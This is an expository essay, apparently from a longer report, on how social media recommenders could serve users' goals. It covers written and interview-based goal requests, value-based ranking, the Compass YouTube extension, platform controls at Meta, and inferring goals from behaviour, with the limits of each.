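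Most people won't change the setting, so they will see whatever the default gives them. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to opt in, but 35% left them hidden when the app hid them by default. Neither figure measures how many people endorse hiding like counts, and a company that sets the default can't claim that users chose the result.

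A company that earns money from viewing time has a conflict of interest in choosing that default. It would be better to adapt the Georgetown proposal for deliberating groups. A random sample of users could try feeds with different shares of endorsed content for several weeks and then recommend a starting point. The company could publish the setting and survey other users for regret. The sample's choice would still be wrong for many people, including those who want only light entertainment after work. They need a control they can find, and one platform at the 2024 workshop showed that measures such as prompting people or placing controls on each item can increase the use of controls as much as tenfold.

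## Goals that users state in their own words

In a written request, people can state goals that the designer of a survey or preset menu didn't think of, and a language model can now check every post in a feed against that request. Vendrov and Nixon's 2019 idea of letting people describe their long-term goals in plain language has therefore become practical. By late 2026, researchers had tested several systems close to it, and Instagram, Threads and Facebook all accepted typed requests.

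### From a sentence to a ranking

Suppose a user types, "I want to be able to chat with my neighbour from Peru." A recommender can't sort videos by that sentence directly, so a language model first expands it into criteria it can check against a single video, such as spoken Spanish, everyday topics, a pace that suits a beginner and little grammatical jargon. The model then reads the available information about each candidate video and scores how well the video meets the criteria, say from 0 to 1. The platform combines this score with its own score for the video.

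The table uses the earlier scores for the celebrity clip and the Spanish lesson and adds a third invented video.

| Video | Platform's score | Fit with Mara's goal | Total, with a weight of 1 on fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity clip | 2.45 | 0 | 2.45 |
| Spanish lesson on verb endings | 1.01 | 0.4 | 1.41 |
| Two Peruvian cooks chatting in slow Spanish | 1.60 | 0.9 | 2.50 |

The lesson would need a weight of more than 3.6 to rank above the clip, but the video of the cooks needs only about 0.95. A detailed goal can make a user easier to serve, because the software can look for videos that suit both her goal and her tastes.

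Each step can also fail separately. Mara might forget to mention that she already knows the basics. The model might wrongly infer that she is planning a trip to Peru, or judge a video by a misleading title.

A designer can also rank by the goal alone, reserve some places for videos that meet it, or use it to reorder a shortlist the platform has already drawn up. Outside researchers often reorder a shortlist because they don't control the rest of the system. But reordering can't show Mara a conversation in Spanish if the platform has used her history to shortlist 500 celebrity clips.

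### Ranking posts by the values they express

Some people want to change the general character of a feed, for example to see more kindness and less showing off. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a system for such requests. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with compatible ones side by side and conflicting ones, such as caring and achievement, on opposite sides.

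GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The user gives each value a weight between −1 (show less) and 1 (show more). The software multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results to get the post's score. Suppose Mara gives caring a weight of 1, novelty a weight of −0.5 and everything else 0. A post about a devoted nurse, rated 5 for caring and 0 for novelty, scores 5. A post about a dramatic rescue, rated 4 for caring and 6 for novelty, scores 1. A post about a celebrity feud, rated 0 for caring and 6 for novelty, scores −3.

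GPT-4o's ratings seem good enough for this purpose. On 4,562 posts, each labelled by at least four people, its ratings were off from the human consensus by 0.95 points on average. An individual labeller was off from the average of the others by 1.07 points.

The system keeps the platform's order for posts with equal scores but otherwise ignores predicted engagement. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found that they did not need to include it because the posts came from Twitter's "For You" feed, which had already selected them largely for engagement.

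One study tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by a value they held strongly. In March 2025, 141 American Twitter users answered a 57-item questionnaire about their values. Software then took up to about 270 posts from each person's feed and showed them two lists of 20, one ranked by one of their strongly held values and the other in Twitter's order. Participants identified the list with more of that value in 76% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. They recognised caring 90% of the time but did no better than chance on "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting others.

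In July 2025, 250 participants set the weights themselves with sliders. They picked out the feed that followed their settings 63% of the time. The rate was 73% for those who had moved one slider and about 62% for those who had moved more than one. Within the second group, the number of sliders moved made little difference.

These results show only that the settings had a noticeable effect. People could easily recognise a feed full of caring posts and still find it tedious to read. Neither study tested whether people would choose the value-ranked feed for everyday use or benefit from it.

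Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1) between the order that people's settings produced and Twitter's order. They infer that current algorithms do not reflect the values users want to see. That inference is too strong, because the value scores leave out a lot that users care about. For example, a post about Mara's favourite football team and one about a team she has never heard of could express the same values.

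A list of values is also a poor way to state a specific goal. For someone who wants to learn Spanish, the closest value is probably the freedom to cultivate one's own ideas and abilities, which an essay on chess openings might express equally well. The values people hold may also differ from the ones they want to read about. Someone who values personal safety, for example, may not want to see posts about burglaries. Among the 47 participants who could move all the sliders, settings correlated only moderately with questionnaire answers (0.39 on average). Separate sliders also can't express conditions, such as wanting caring posts only when the subject is politics.

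### Interviewing people about the feed they want

People can express such conditions in ordinary language, but they tend to leave them out. Someone who asks for sports news but forgets to say that they follow American football and basketball may get a feed full of soccer. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the articulation gap in *Social Media Feed Elicitation* and try to close it with an interview.

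A language model asks the user about the purpose of the feed, then its topics, and then the qualities that make a post welcome or unwelcome. It gives examples with its questions and tries to raise cases the user has overlooked. When one participant asked for posts about "my community", the model asked which city or region that meant, and the participant said northeast Ohio.

The model turns the answers into a detailed specification and applies it in two stages. It first discards posts on irrelevant subjects and then rates the quality of the rest from 0 to 1. Popowski and colleagues separated the stages because a single combined prompt gave high ratings to posts that broke a topic rule but had other qualities the user wanted. If Mara asked for warm, funny posts in Spanish, a combined prompt might give a high rating to a warm, funny post in English.

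An early version of the system had disappointing results in a test with 102 people. Everyone wrote a free-form description of a feed. Some then took the interview, while the others wrote a second description with the help of written advice. Of those interviewed, 40% preferred the feed the interview produced and 38% preferred the feed from their first description. Yet they had overwhelmingly approved the preferences the interview added, and they approved of 67% of the posts in the interview's feed, compared with 60% in the first feed.

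Popowski and colleagues think the main problem was that the interview collected preferences without establishing which mattered most. One participant first asked for "more positive posts to enjoy my life", but the interview moved on to fashion and produced 170 words on topics such as the inner workings of high-fashion ateliers. The participant preferred the first feed because it was more positive.

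A short description sets priorities by leaving things out. If Mara writes only that she wants cheerful posts, cheerfulness decides the whole ranking. If an interview then adds nine more preferences and the software weights all ten equally, a gloomy post that satisfies the other nine will rank above a cheerful one that satisfies only five of them. Mara may dislike the resulting feed even though she sincerely holds all ten preferences.

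A shortage of suitable posts probably contributed too. Eight participants complained about irrelevant posts in the interview feed. In four of those cases, the posts had much lower quality ratings than those in the first feed, apparently because the specification had ruled out nearly every available post.

The revised interviewer asked people to mark each answer as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. Popowski and colleagues tested it with 400 people and up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. This time 48% preferred the interview feed, 29% preferred the feed from their first description and 23% were neutral. Participants liked more of the interview feed's posts (56% compared with 50%) and disliked fewer (22% compared with 28%). The group that wrote a second description with advice split almost evenly between its two feeds, so the advice alone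 did not produce a feed that people clearly preferred.

The importance ratings may not explain the improvement, because the researchers also rewrote the interviewer's instructions to avoid excessive detail and requests for posts that were unlikely to exist. They did not test the ratings separately. The first study was also small enough that it could have missed an advantage as large as the one in the second. Missing priorities are a good explanation for some participants' complaints, but how much they affected the overall result is uncertain.

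The interview may also have made people more exacting, since those who took it gave lower ratings than the other group even to posts from their first description. They often echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. This fits Slovic's finding that people construct some preferences when asked for them. Popowski and colleagues therefore recommend that systems present suggestions as provisional and let people revise their answers. Showing people some posts before settling the specification would also help, since Mara may agree that she wants "authentic street interviews" and change her mind after seeing three.

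The system rated posts one at a time, so even with a well-made specification it could not balance different kinds of content across a feed. Some participants found the interview feed "extremely repetitive". The system could find Mara good posts in Spanish, but it couldn't keep them to a third of her feed. The study measured satisfaction in a single session, so it doesn't show whether people would still like their feeds a month later.

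### Reflection during viewing

People's goals change, and most platforms keep learning from behaviour after a user has stated a goal. If Mara asks for Spanish on Sunday and watches celebrity clips for the rest of the week, her clicks may soon outweigh her request.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a browser extension for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The extension works with "reflective preferences", which are preferences about a feed that people form while reflecting on how they use it. It therefore prompts people to reflect while they watch and doesn't rely on them already knowing what they want.

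In Compass, a user enters a title, such as "Spanish conversation", and chooses "See More" or "Avoid". Compass then writes a short list of the kinds of video that might qualify. When it can't determine whether a video matches, it prompts the user to decide and revises the list. If the user accepts a video of a market trader haggling in Lima, for example, the list might expand to include unscripted street scenes. Compass also suggests new preferences after a user dislikes a video, and periodically summarises what the user has been watching.

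Compass has to judge each video before it appears on screen. YouTube loads a queue of Shorts in advance, which gives Compass time to collect a video's description and three still images. A language model summarises these, and Compass converts the summary and the user's preference into lists of numbers that it can compare quickly. In a test on 408 pairs of videos and preferences, the comparison worked better with only a preference's title than with the longer list of qualifying videos. Barua and colleagues kept the list anyway because people can inspect and correct it.

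Compass has three ways to stop behaviour from pulling the feed back:

- It checks how many videos in the feed over the past 48 hours match each "See More" preference. If the share falls below 6%, it searches for suitable videos and plays and likes them in a background tab, so that YouTube's algorithm receives signs of interest in them.
- If YouTube responds too slowly, Compass inserts matching videos into the feed itself.
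- It removes videos that match an "Avoid" preference before the user sees them.

The background viewing is an ingenious way for outsiders, who can't change YouTube's formula, to change the behaviour it learns from. It creates the viewing history of the viewer Mara wants to be. It works only as long as YouTube treats simulated viewing as real, and it would be unnecessary if YouTube added her stated preference to the formula directly.

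In a ten-day study, eight people used Compass and seven used a version without the prompts or the continuous corrections. The second group could still enter preferences on a separate page. This version then simulated viewing once for each "See More" preference and filtered out unwanted videos. They could press a button to repeat the simulation. Each participant in the study had up to five half-hour sessions.

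| Average per participant | Compass | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Refinements to preferences | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of feed matching "See More" preferences | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Rounds of simulated viewing | 21.5 | 5.9 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The seven people in the comparison group made one refinement in total, and one of them forgot the system existed, calling it "out of sight, out of mind". The two groups rated their versions about equally easy to use, so the prompts don't seem to have spoiled casual viewing.

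A sample of 15 can reveal a very large difference but can't measure it precisely. A rough calculation from the variation within each group suggests that the true difference in matching content could be anywhere from about 10 to 48 percentage points. The researchers recruited participants through personal contacts and word of mouth. Most were young, and each received $80. Barua and colleagues call the results suggestive.

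The refinement count also partly reflects the design, because Compass asked for refinements and the comparison version did not. Compass users made 73 of their 92 refinements in the feed, which is decent evidence that people will answer short questions while watching, at least for ten days. A refinement can broaden a preference, and more videos match a broad preference than a narrow one, so this may explain some of the gap in matching content.

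The study provides little evidence about long-term drift. Feeds in the comparison group moved closer to people's stated preferences with each session, although they never came as close as the Compass feeds. Participants had also agreed not to use the same YouTube account outside the study, which removed much of the everyday behaviour that might have moved a feed away from those preferences. Compass users felt more in control of their feeds, but their ratings of time well spent were not significantly higher. A longer trial that allowed ordinary viewing would be a much better test of the corrections.

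### Topic requests and endorsed goals

Participants in the Compass study mostly entered topics, such as "New York Restaurants" and "Champions League". A topic describes what posts should be about, while an endorsed goal describes what they should help the user do or become. To take an invented example, "more cooking" calls for different videos than "help me cook at home".

| Video | Fits "more cooking"? | Fits "help me cook at home"? |
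|---|---|---|
| A chef carves a 200-kilo tuna | Yes | No |
| Lentil soup in 20 minutes | Yes | Yes |
| How to plan a week's food shopping | Perhaps not | Yes |
| The tenth soup recipe of the evening | Yes | Probably not, since it's time to cook |

To serve a user's cooking goal, the software needs information about the user's skill, budget and kitchen, and perhaps about whether last week's recipe worked. It also needs some criterion for when to stop making recommendations. A topic request requires none of this, because any popular cooking video can satisfy it. As with any stated preference, the user may not endorse the topic request.

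### What Instagram, Threads and Facebook offer

The main platform controls available in late 2026 are built around topics. Instagram launched Your Algorithm for its Reels videos in December 2025, according to its *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025). Instagram extended the control to the Explore page in April 2026 and to the main feed in June. Users can edit an AI-generated summary of the topics Instagram predicts will interest them, and can type in topics they want to see more or less of. A label such as "From Running" marks a post shown because of one of these interests.

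*Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (Meta, 2026) describes a more public version on Threads, Meta's text-based network. Users write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and says what they want to see more or less of, and the request changes their feed for three days. That suits someone who wants to follow a basketball game or avoid spoilers for a television series, but three days is short for a long-term goal such as learning Spanish.

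Facebook introduced its own Your Algorithm later in 2026. Users can list topics and describe what they want in their own words. If they mark a post as interesting or uninteresting, Facebook may ask them why. Meta says its language models can take account of the "interests, context, and intent" behind a request. It also says the ranking combines the text with what Facebook already infers from behaviour, but does not say how much weight the text gets.

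All three controls accept "more cooking". Meta's *User Control* describes both Your Algorithm and Dear Algo as ways to enter "interest topics". People can also type "help me cook at home" into Facebook's box or a Dear Algo post, and a language model may well respond by picking simpler recipes. But Meta has not described any step that checks whether recommendations help people reach a goal, so the controls may accept a goal without serving it. A user can partly test this by asking for help with home cooking and seeing whether the tuna still appears.

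The controls also reject some clear requests. Engadget's *Don't like your Facebook feed?* reports that Instagram's version rejected both "posts from people I follow" as an interest and a request for fewer ads. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, reported in June that the control handled only interest topics, although Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that support for requests about people, moods and types of content was being developed. These rejections matter because wanting fewer ads or more posts from friends is at least as likely to be a considered preference as wanting more posts about running.

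When Instagram accepts a request, it gives the request limited influence. Its vice president of product, Tessa Lyons, told Fast Company that Your Algorithm is "one input" and that people will still see other content. A fair reason for this is that people also use Reels to discover interests they wouldn't have thought to type in. But users don't know how much weight a request gets, so when one fails, they can't tell whether Instagram misunderstood it or predicted engagement outweighed it.

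Stated interests also have commercial value. Lyons said the feature helps Instagram learn about changes quickly, so that someone who adopts a cat sees kitten videos immediately instead of after a few days. Fast Company expects the same information to help Instagram target ads more closely, though it does not quote Instagram as saying so. The prediction is plausible because advertisers would value a typed list of interests.

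Instagram and Threads both make it easy to share requests. Instagram users can post their interests in a Story, and Fast Company reports that followers can replicate some of them. On Threads, users who repost someone's Dear Algo request apply it to their own feed. Mara could borrow a request from a friend who speaks good Spanish, which would be a simple way to choose someone to emulate. But a request worded for a fluent speaker could fill a beginner's feed with videos she can't follow.

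### The objection that few people use controls

A control can't help people who never use it. Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed* (2026) says of Instagram's feature, "People won't use it, of course". It argues that most people want to open an app and scroll, and that Meta can safely offer the control because so few will use it. Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* suggests that the feature provides an illusion of control and eases public pressure on the company.

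Neither article gives usage figures for Your Algorithm, but the prediction fits the low use of controls that platforms reported at the 2024 workshop. Barua and colleagues cite research in which people overlooked feed settings or forgot to return to them, and note that few people build a feed even on platforms that allow it. In their own study, the seven people in the comparison group knew about the control, had help installing it and were paid to take part, yet they pressed the button to realign their feeds fewer than twice each on average.

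Low use may partly reflect poor design. Many controls sit several taps away from the feed and have effects that people can't see. Compass users pressed the like and dislike buttons more often than the comparison group did, which Barua and colleagues attribute to Compass responding visibly. Instagram seems to have drawn a similar lesson. According to Social Media Today, it is testing or considering a panel that users pull down from the home screen, prompts between Reels, and conversational questions. Better placement will probably raise use, but Instagram has less reason to promote a control if it shortens visits.

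Counting how often people use a control can also understate its value. If Mara writes one good request in January and the feed follows it all year, the log will contain a single use. A few people can also write descriptions that serve many others. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky offers tens of thousands of custom feeds, some with tens of thousands of users, so most people who benefit from a custom feed did not have to describe one.

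Some people who leave a setting alone are satisfied, but others don't know it exists or doubt that it works. Mosseri acknowledged, in remarks quoted by Social Media Today, that people used to shape their feeds by choosing whom to follow, but that this tool "quietly stopped working" as recommendations took over. Someone who spent years choosing accounts and then saw those choices lose their effect has a good reason not to bother listing topics.

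These replies make a strong case for offering written goals, because people who care enough to write one may gain a lot and everyone else loses little. But written goals still seem unlikely to change most people's feeds. Short questions during viewing could reach more people, if the early results from Compass hold up outside a paid study. To serve the goals of people who never answer, a platform has to infer those goals from other evidence.

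## Goals that the system infers

Many people never type a request or answer a survey, but their behaviour still hints at what they are trying to do. Someone who reads about visas, compares rents in Madrid and looks up Spanish verb endings may well be planning to move to Spain. Software that draws this conclusion has inferred a goal that the person never stated. An inferred aspiration is an inferred goal that the person's behaviour doesn't yet match.

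Armstrong and Mindermann proved that the same behaviour fits many different goals, so software can infer a goal only by making assumptions about how people normally act. Language models learn such assumptions from their training text, which helps them make plausible guesses, but these can still be wrong.

### From screenshots to motives

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, describe a method for inferring people's motives from several days of computer use. It has four steps:

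1. **Observations.** Software takes screenshots as a person types and clicks, and AI models turn them into short factual statements. One might record that a user asked ChatGPT to make her paper more theoretical and then rejected the result as pretentious.
2. **Overlapping groups.** A language model looks at a whole day's observations and groups those that conflict or form a pattern. An observation can belong to several groups or to none. Juggling administrative tasks suggests overcommitment alongside volunteering for extra work, but procrastination alongside a pile of urgent, unfinished tasks.
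3. **Insights.** The model proposes a motive to explain each group and keeps a link to the evidence. The user who rejected the pretentious draft, for example, may want to write faster with AI but also want to keep her own voice.
4. **Repeated synthesis.** The model then groups the daily insights in the same way to find motives that recur across days. Each final insight comes with its evidence and the situations it applies to, such as academic work only.

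Most earlier methods group observations that are similar, recent or obviously important, while overlapping groups can connect behaviour that looks unrelated. Suppose a user named Mara closes a Spanish lesson after a minute on Monday, saves a video about Peruvian food on Tuesday and looks up a Spanish greeting on Wednesday. The model might infer that she wants to talk to her Peruvian neighbour but dislikes formal lessons. It might also infer that she is planning a holiday. Since each layer uses only the conclusions of the layer below, a mistaken conclusion about Wednesday can become part of a confident account of her whole week.

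### Depth and accuracy

In a test of behavior latticing, nine graduate students and research assistants in computer science rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. Half the statements came from behavior latticing and half from an earlier system that mostly reports facts, such as which timer website someone uses when working.

| Average rating | Behavior latticing | Earlier system |
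|---|---|---|
| Reveals something important about who I am | 1.17 | −0.37 |
| Is accurate | 1.30 | 1.72 |

The difference in depth is large and statistically significant. The data don't support Zhao and colleagues' further claim that the method does not sacrifice accuracy. They base this claim on their main test, which found no significant difference (p = 0.08), but a test with only nine people can miss a real loss. A rough calculation from the reported test suggests that the true difference could be anywhere from a loss of about 0.9 points to almost nothing. A second test, reported in an appendix, found a significant loss (p = 0.04), and a third did not (p = 0.09). The method most likely gains a lot of depth and loses a little accuracy.

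Another 12 people, all students, let the software record their screens for at least four days. An AI assistant called Dawn used the inferred motives to propose help with their current tasks. For someone writing a report on social media, Dawn proposed splitting the work into small tasks with scheduled breaks, while a comparison assistant given only the task proposed an outline. Participants rated Dawn's proposals higher for addressing their underlying needs (4.60 against 3.84 out of 7) and equally useful for the immediate task (4.87 for both). Inferred motives can therefore make help feel more relevant. But a proposal can be helpful even if the inferred motive is wrong, since most people writing a long report would benefit from scheduled breaks.

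Some of the inferences were wrong in ways that would affect recommendations. One woman said that several described her only as she was during spring break, when the recording took place. For another participant, the system inferred a tension between cooking with friends and his research. He briefly wondered whether he had a problem, then decided that the two did compete for his time but that this wasn't a bad thing. A recommender that accepted the inference might have hidden cooking videos from him, though he was happy to cook.

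### Inferred and declared interests at Meta

Meta uses a more cautious approach for the interests it displays in Instagram's Your Algorithm. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which has different rules for interests it infers and those users declare.

A language model proposes a phrase for an interest, such as "trail running", based on the user's recent activity. The software then searches the user's history for supporting events, such as watched or liked videos. Meta required at least three supporting events for an interest to appear in the displayed profile. An inferred interest can expire when the evidence for it weakens.

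If Mara declares an interest by typing "Spanish conversation", CLEAR can start looking for matching videos immediately, even if she has never watched one. It stores her request separately from its own inferences, which cannot overwrite it, and keeps it until she changes it. The same protection applies if she removes an interest. This division is sensible because her request is an instruction, whereas an inference about her could be false.

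In Meta's review, 393 users gave 7,261 ratings and rated about 88.5% of the inferred interests displayed to them as accurate. Of the rejected interests, 41% reflected content that people had viewed without being personally interested in it, and 29% reflected passing interests. In these cases, the system may have correctly identified what people had viewed but drawn the wrong conclusion about their interests. Like Facebook's survey about interests, the review did not ask whether people wanted those interests to guide their feeds.

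Declared interests affected recommendations. On average, users received a matching video for 79.6% of their new interests on the day they added them. In a randomised experiment, switching off the components that serve these interests lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

People liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared, compared with 9.90% of their other recommendations. But they also skipped the matching videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. This could be because people declare some interests that they endorse but find less gripping. The same pattern could also arise if the matching videos were worse, and the comparison was not randomised.

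### Goals with little behaviour behind them

The requirement for supporting events works badly for aspirations, which by definition go beyond what a person already does. To measure what happens as the requirement gets stricter, Guo and colleagues compared the interests that met it against a reference profile written by a language model.

| Minimum supporting events | Share of kept interests that match the reference | Share of reference interests kept |
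|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.9% | 46.2% |
| 1 | 74.5% | 41.5% |
| 3 | 77.4% | 28.7% |

Requiring three events removed more than a third of the matching interests that the system would otherwise have kept. The share removed is probably higher for aspirations. If Mara's recent history contains 200 celebrity clips and two Spanish lessons, the system keeps celebrity gossip as an interest and drops Spanish. Without the rule, it would keep Spanish, but it would also keep a guess that she wants to become an actress.

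A benchmark can build in the same bias. *GISTBench* (Fostiropoulos, Azhar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can infer interests from a user's history, and counts an interest as grounded only if enough engagement supports it. This is a good way to catch invented interests, but it would also reject a correct guess about a goal that the user has barely acted on. A company that trained its models to score well on the benchmark would therefore discourage such guesses.

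Systems that infer goals from computer use can miss goals that people pursue mostly offline. *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026) describes Tempo, a system that infers long-term goals from a week of computer use. In a 14-person trial, Tempo mostly found work-related goals, but participants said that much of what mattered most to their goals, such as their health and relationships, happened away from the computer. One participant said that Tempo would need to know about their life before the laptop.

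If few people have a goal, even a detector that picks up faint signs of it will often be wrong about the people it flags. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who watch marathon videos, 100 want to run a marathon. A detector correctly flags 80 of these 100 people, or 80%, and wrongly flags 90 of the other 900, or 10%. It is right about 80 of the 170 people it flags, or 47%.

The result depends heavily on how common the goal is, even if the detector stays the same:

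| People who want to run a marathon, per 1,000 viewers | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% |

A stricter detector might catch only half of the 100 would-be runners but wrongly flag just 2% of the others. About 74% of its flags would be correct (50 of 68), but it would miss 50 people who might have welcomed help. To choose between the two detectors, a platform needs to know how many viewers really want to run. It cannot tell this from what they watch, so the obvious solution is to ask them.

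### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Suppose the platform asks all 170 flagged people whether they would like to run a marathon, and 76 of the 80 who have the goal (95%) say yes. How reliable a "yes" is then depends on how many of the 90 wrongly flagged people also say yes.

| Wrongly flagged people who say yes | Share of all "yes" answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 89% |
| 40% | 68% |
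| 80% | 51% |

In the last row, asking has barely improved on the original 47%.

The Barnum effect is the tendency to accept a vague description that would fit many people as an accurate account of oneself. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, Agudo and Matute (2021) asked people to answer personality questions and then gave everyone the same vaguely worded report. Participants thought an algorithm had written the report for them and rated its accuracy 6.71 out of 9 on average.

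People find such descriptions more convincing when they are flattering. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) gave 238 people made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly from AI, astrology or a personality test. On a seven-point scale, people who received favourable predictions rated them 1.19 points more valid than people who received unfavourable ones did. Participants also rated the supposed AI predictions 0.66 points more valid than the astrological ones. *Personality assessment usage and mental health among Chinese adolescents* lists a scientific source and a professional procedure among the factors that strengthen the Barnum effect. Software that has analysed someone's screen for a week seems to have both.

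There is some reason to doubt the ratings that inferred goals receive. One insight that Zhao and colleagues give as an example of accuracy, that a student pursues several commitments without a single clear focus, would fit a great many students. Some of Tempo's inferences were much more specific, such as one about mentoring others and following development in the participant's home country. But Tempo also had each participant's answers to 12 questions about their life and priorities, so participants may partly have been recognising their own answers. Sapkota and colleagues report that several people accepted an inferred goal without checking the evidence because they found it validating.

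A better test would also show people inferences drawn from someone else's screen, which ought to be wrong, and measure how often they agree. *AI and My Values* (2026) used a similar control with 20 participants, who rated AI personas designed to answer in their voice. One persona drew on the participant's chat history, another on a questionnaire, a third had the opposite values and a fourth was random. The chat-based persona scored higher than the questionnaire-based and random ones, so participants weren't just approving everything. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which describes the same kind of test, reports a correlation of about 0.58 between the AI's predictions of people's values and the people's own answers. This suggests that software can learn something about people's values, but many individual predictions will still be wrong.

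People also give answers that others would approve of. For example, they may be reluctant to tell an app that they don't want to get fit or learn anything. Observation can have a similar effect on behaviour. During the Tempo study, one person worked harder than usual, another suppressed distractions and a third blocked WhatsApp, so their screens may have shown how they wanted to behave. This can still be useful to a system looking for aspirations, because what people do for an audience can reveal a goal they sincerely hold, but it may equally reveal only what they think the audience admires. A few participants said that they became less aware of the recording as the week went on, so longer observation may reduce the problem.

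### When an inference creates its own evidence

An inferred goal can also change the behaviour that the system later uses to check it. Suppose Mara watches one documentary about a marathon, and the system then raises the number of running videos in her feed from 1 in every 100 to 10. She still watches 30% of the running videos she sees, so her expected views of them rise from 0.3 to 3 per 100 videos in her feed, which is enough to satisfy a three-event rule. Her history now seems to support an interest in running, although only the supply of videos has changed.

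This can happen whenever an inference influences a feed and the feed's results are used to make the next inference. One correction is to measure the share of running videos shown to Mara that she watches, which stayed at 30%. CLEAR already counts how often users see videos that match their declared interests, to avoid flooding their feeds. Similar counts for inferred interests would make this correction possible.

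The correction wouldn't help if the inference changed Mara herself. Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, found that people adjust their view of themselves to match ads that they believe were chosen based on their online behaviour. In one experiment, 188 students saw the same ad for a restaurant serving "sophisticated" food (Ohio State University, *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, 2016). The researchers told some of them that the ad was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on characteristics such as age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the first group were more likely to say that the ad implied they had sophisticated tastes and that they would buy a voucher for the restaurant. In another experiment, people who believed that an ad for an environmentally friendly product was based on their browsing were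 more likely to donate to an environmental cause afterwards.

Instagram's "From Running" label resembles those ads because it shows people that the system has drawn a conclusion about them. The ads affected people only when the conclusion was plausible. For example, ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors. A system that infers goals from behaviour will mostly make plausible guesses, so its labels could have the same effect. But the experiments measured short-term reactions to ads, so they don't establish that a feed could give someone a lasting ambition.

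If a system infers that Mara wants to run, and she takes up running because her feed kept suggesting it, the inference was false when the system made it but may be true six months later. She may come to endorse the goal fully, as people can with other preferences they form only when asked. The company still shouldn't count this as a correct detection, because its accuracy figures would then improve as its influence over users grew, whether or not it intended to manipulate them.

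### Remedies and their limits

Showing people what the system has inferred gives them a chance to correct it. In Tempo, participants could trace each goal back to the activities and screenshots behind it, and 93% said they could understand why the system had proposed its goals. Only 43% said this about a simpler screen that listed screenshots under each goal, although the two screens also showed different goals. This evidence helps only if people look at it and can judge it. Fostiropoulos and colleagues cite user studies in which people often could not tell when an AI model had made up its explanation for a recommendation. Some Tempo participants knew that a goal was wrong but couldn't say what the right one was. One wanted the system to offer several alternatives, which would give it more chances to suggest goals.

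A platform can ask users before it acts on an inferred goal, and can word the question so that their agreement is better evidence for the inference. It could ask Mara which of several goals, if any, she would like help with, instead of telling her that she seems to want to learn Spanish. The list could include randomly chosen goals that sound equally admirable. If users accept the random goals as often as the inferred ones, their agreement isn't evidence that the inferences are good. But even a neutral list can suggest goals that people didn't already have, and many people will ignore the list.

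Letting inferences expire removes passing interests, such as those that a system picks up during spring break. But real aspirations may expire first because users do little that reflects them, while views that the feed itself produced can keep reinforcing a false inference. CLEAR keeps an interest that a user has added or promoted until the user changes it, and Tempo preserves the exact wording of a goal that the user has edited. This is right for a goal that someone thought about, but it would also make a flattering suggestion permanent if a user carelessly accepted it. A system could keep goals that users typed without prompting and, after a month or two, ask users to reconfirm goals that it suggested.

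Delayed ratings test whether recommendations based on an inference seem worthwhile after the first impression fades. A platform could show Mara a few Spanish videos and, several days later, ask her to rate them alongside others she watched. Her ratings would be ambiguous, because she might want to learn Spanish but dislike those particular videos, or rate them highly only because they were funny. The platform would also get too few ratings to check most inferences about most people.

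A randomised trial could test whether the system detects an interest or creates it. The platform would act on its inference for a random half of the people it flags as would-be runners and leave the others' feeds unchanged. If many people with unchanged feeds later search for training plans, the system has detected a real interest. If such searches are common only among people whose feeds changed, the feed probably produced the interest. The trial would measure the system's average accuracy, but it couldn't show whether the system is right about Mara.

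How much evidence a system needs for an inference should depend on how the inference will be used. One unwanted Spanish video wastes a few seconds of Mara's time, so a recommender can reasonably offer it on a guess. It should get her explicit agreement before filling a third of her feed with Spanish videos, and ask her again once she has seen what that feed is like.

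## Reference groups and role models that users choose

Some people find it hard to describe a goal but know who has reached it. Mara, the invented user who wants to learn Spanish, may not know what makes a Spanish article worth reading, but she can name people who read Spanish well. A recommender could let her choose those people as the standard for her feed, then predict what they would value. This could help most with aspirations in Callard's narrow sense, where someone is trying to acquire a value, because people who already have that value can probably judge the early steps better.

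### Groups that set norms and groups used for comparison

The social psychologist Herbert Hyman coined the term "reference group" in 1942, in a study of how people rank their own status. He distinguished the groups people belong to from the groups they use to judge themselves. Hyman (1960) recounted that Theodore Newcomb reached a similar idea while trying to explain why some students at Bennington, a liberal women's college, changed their attitudes and others didn't. Many students from conservative families became more liberal as they came to identify with the faculty.

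*The American Soldier*, a 1949 study, found that soldiers' sense of deprivation depended less on their actual hardships than on whom they compared themselves with. In 1950, the sociologists Robert Merton and Alice Kitt combined such findings into a theory of how people use other people's values or standards as a frame of reference. Two years later, Harold Kelley distinguished two functions of reference groups. A normative group is a source of a person's norms, attitudes and values. A comparative group is a standard against which people measure how well they are doing, as the soldiers did.

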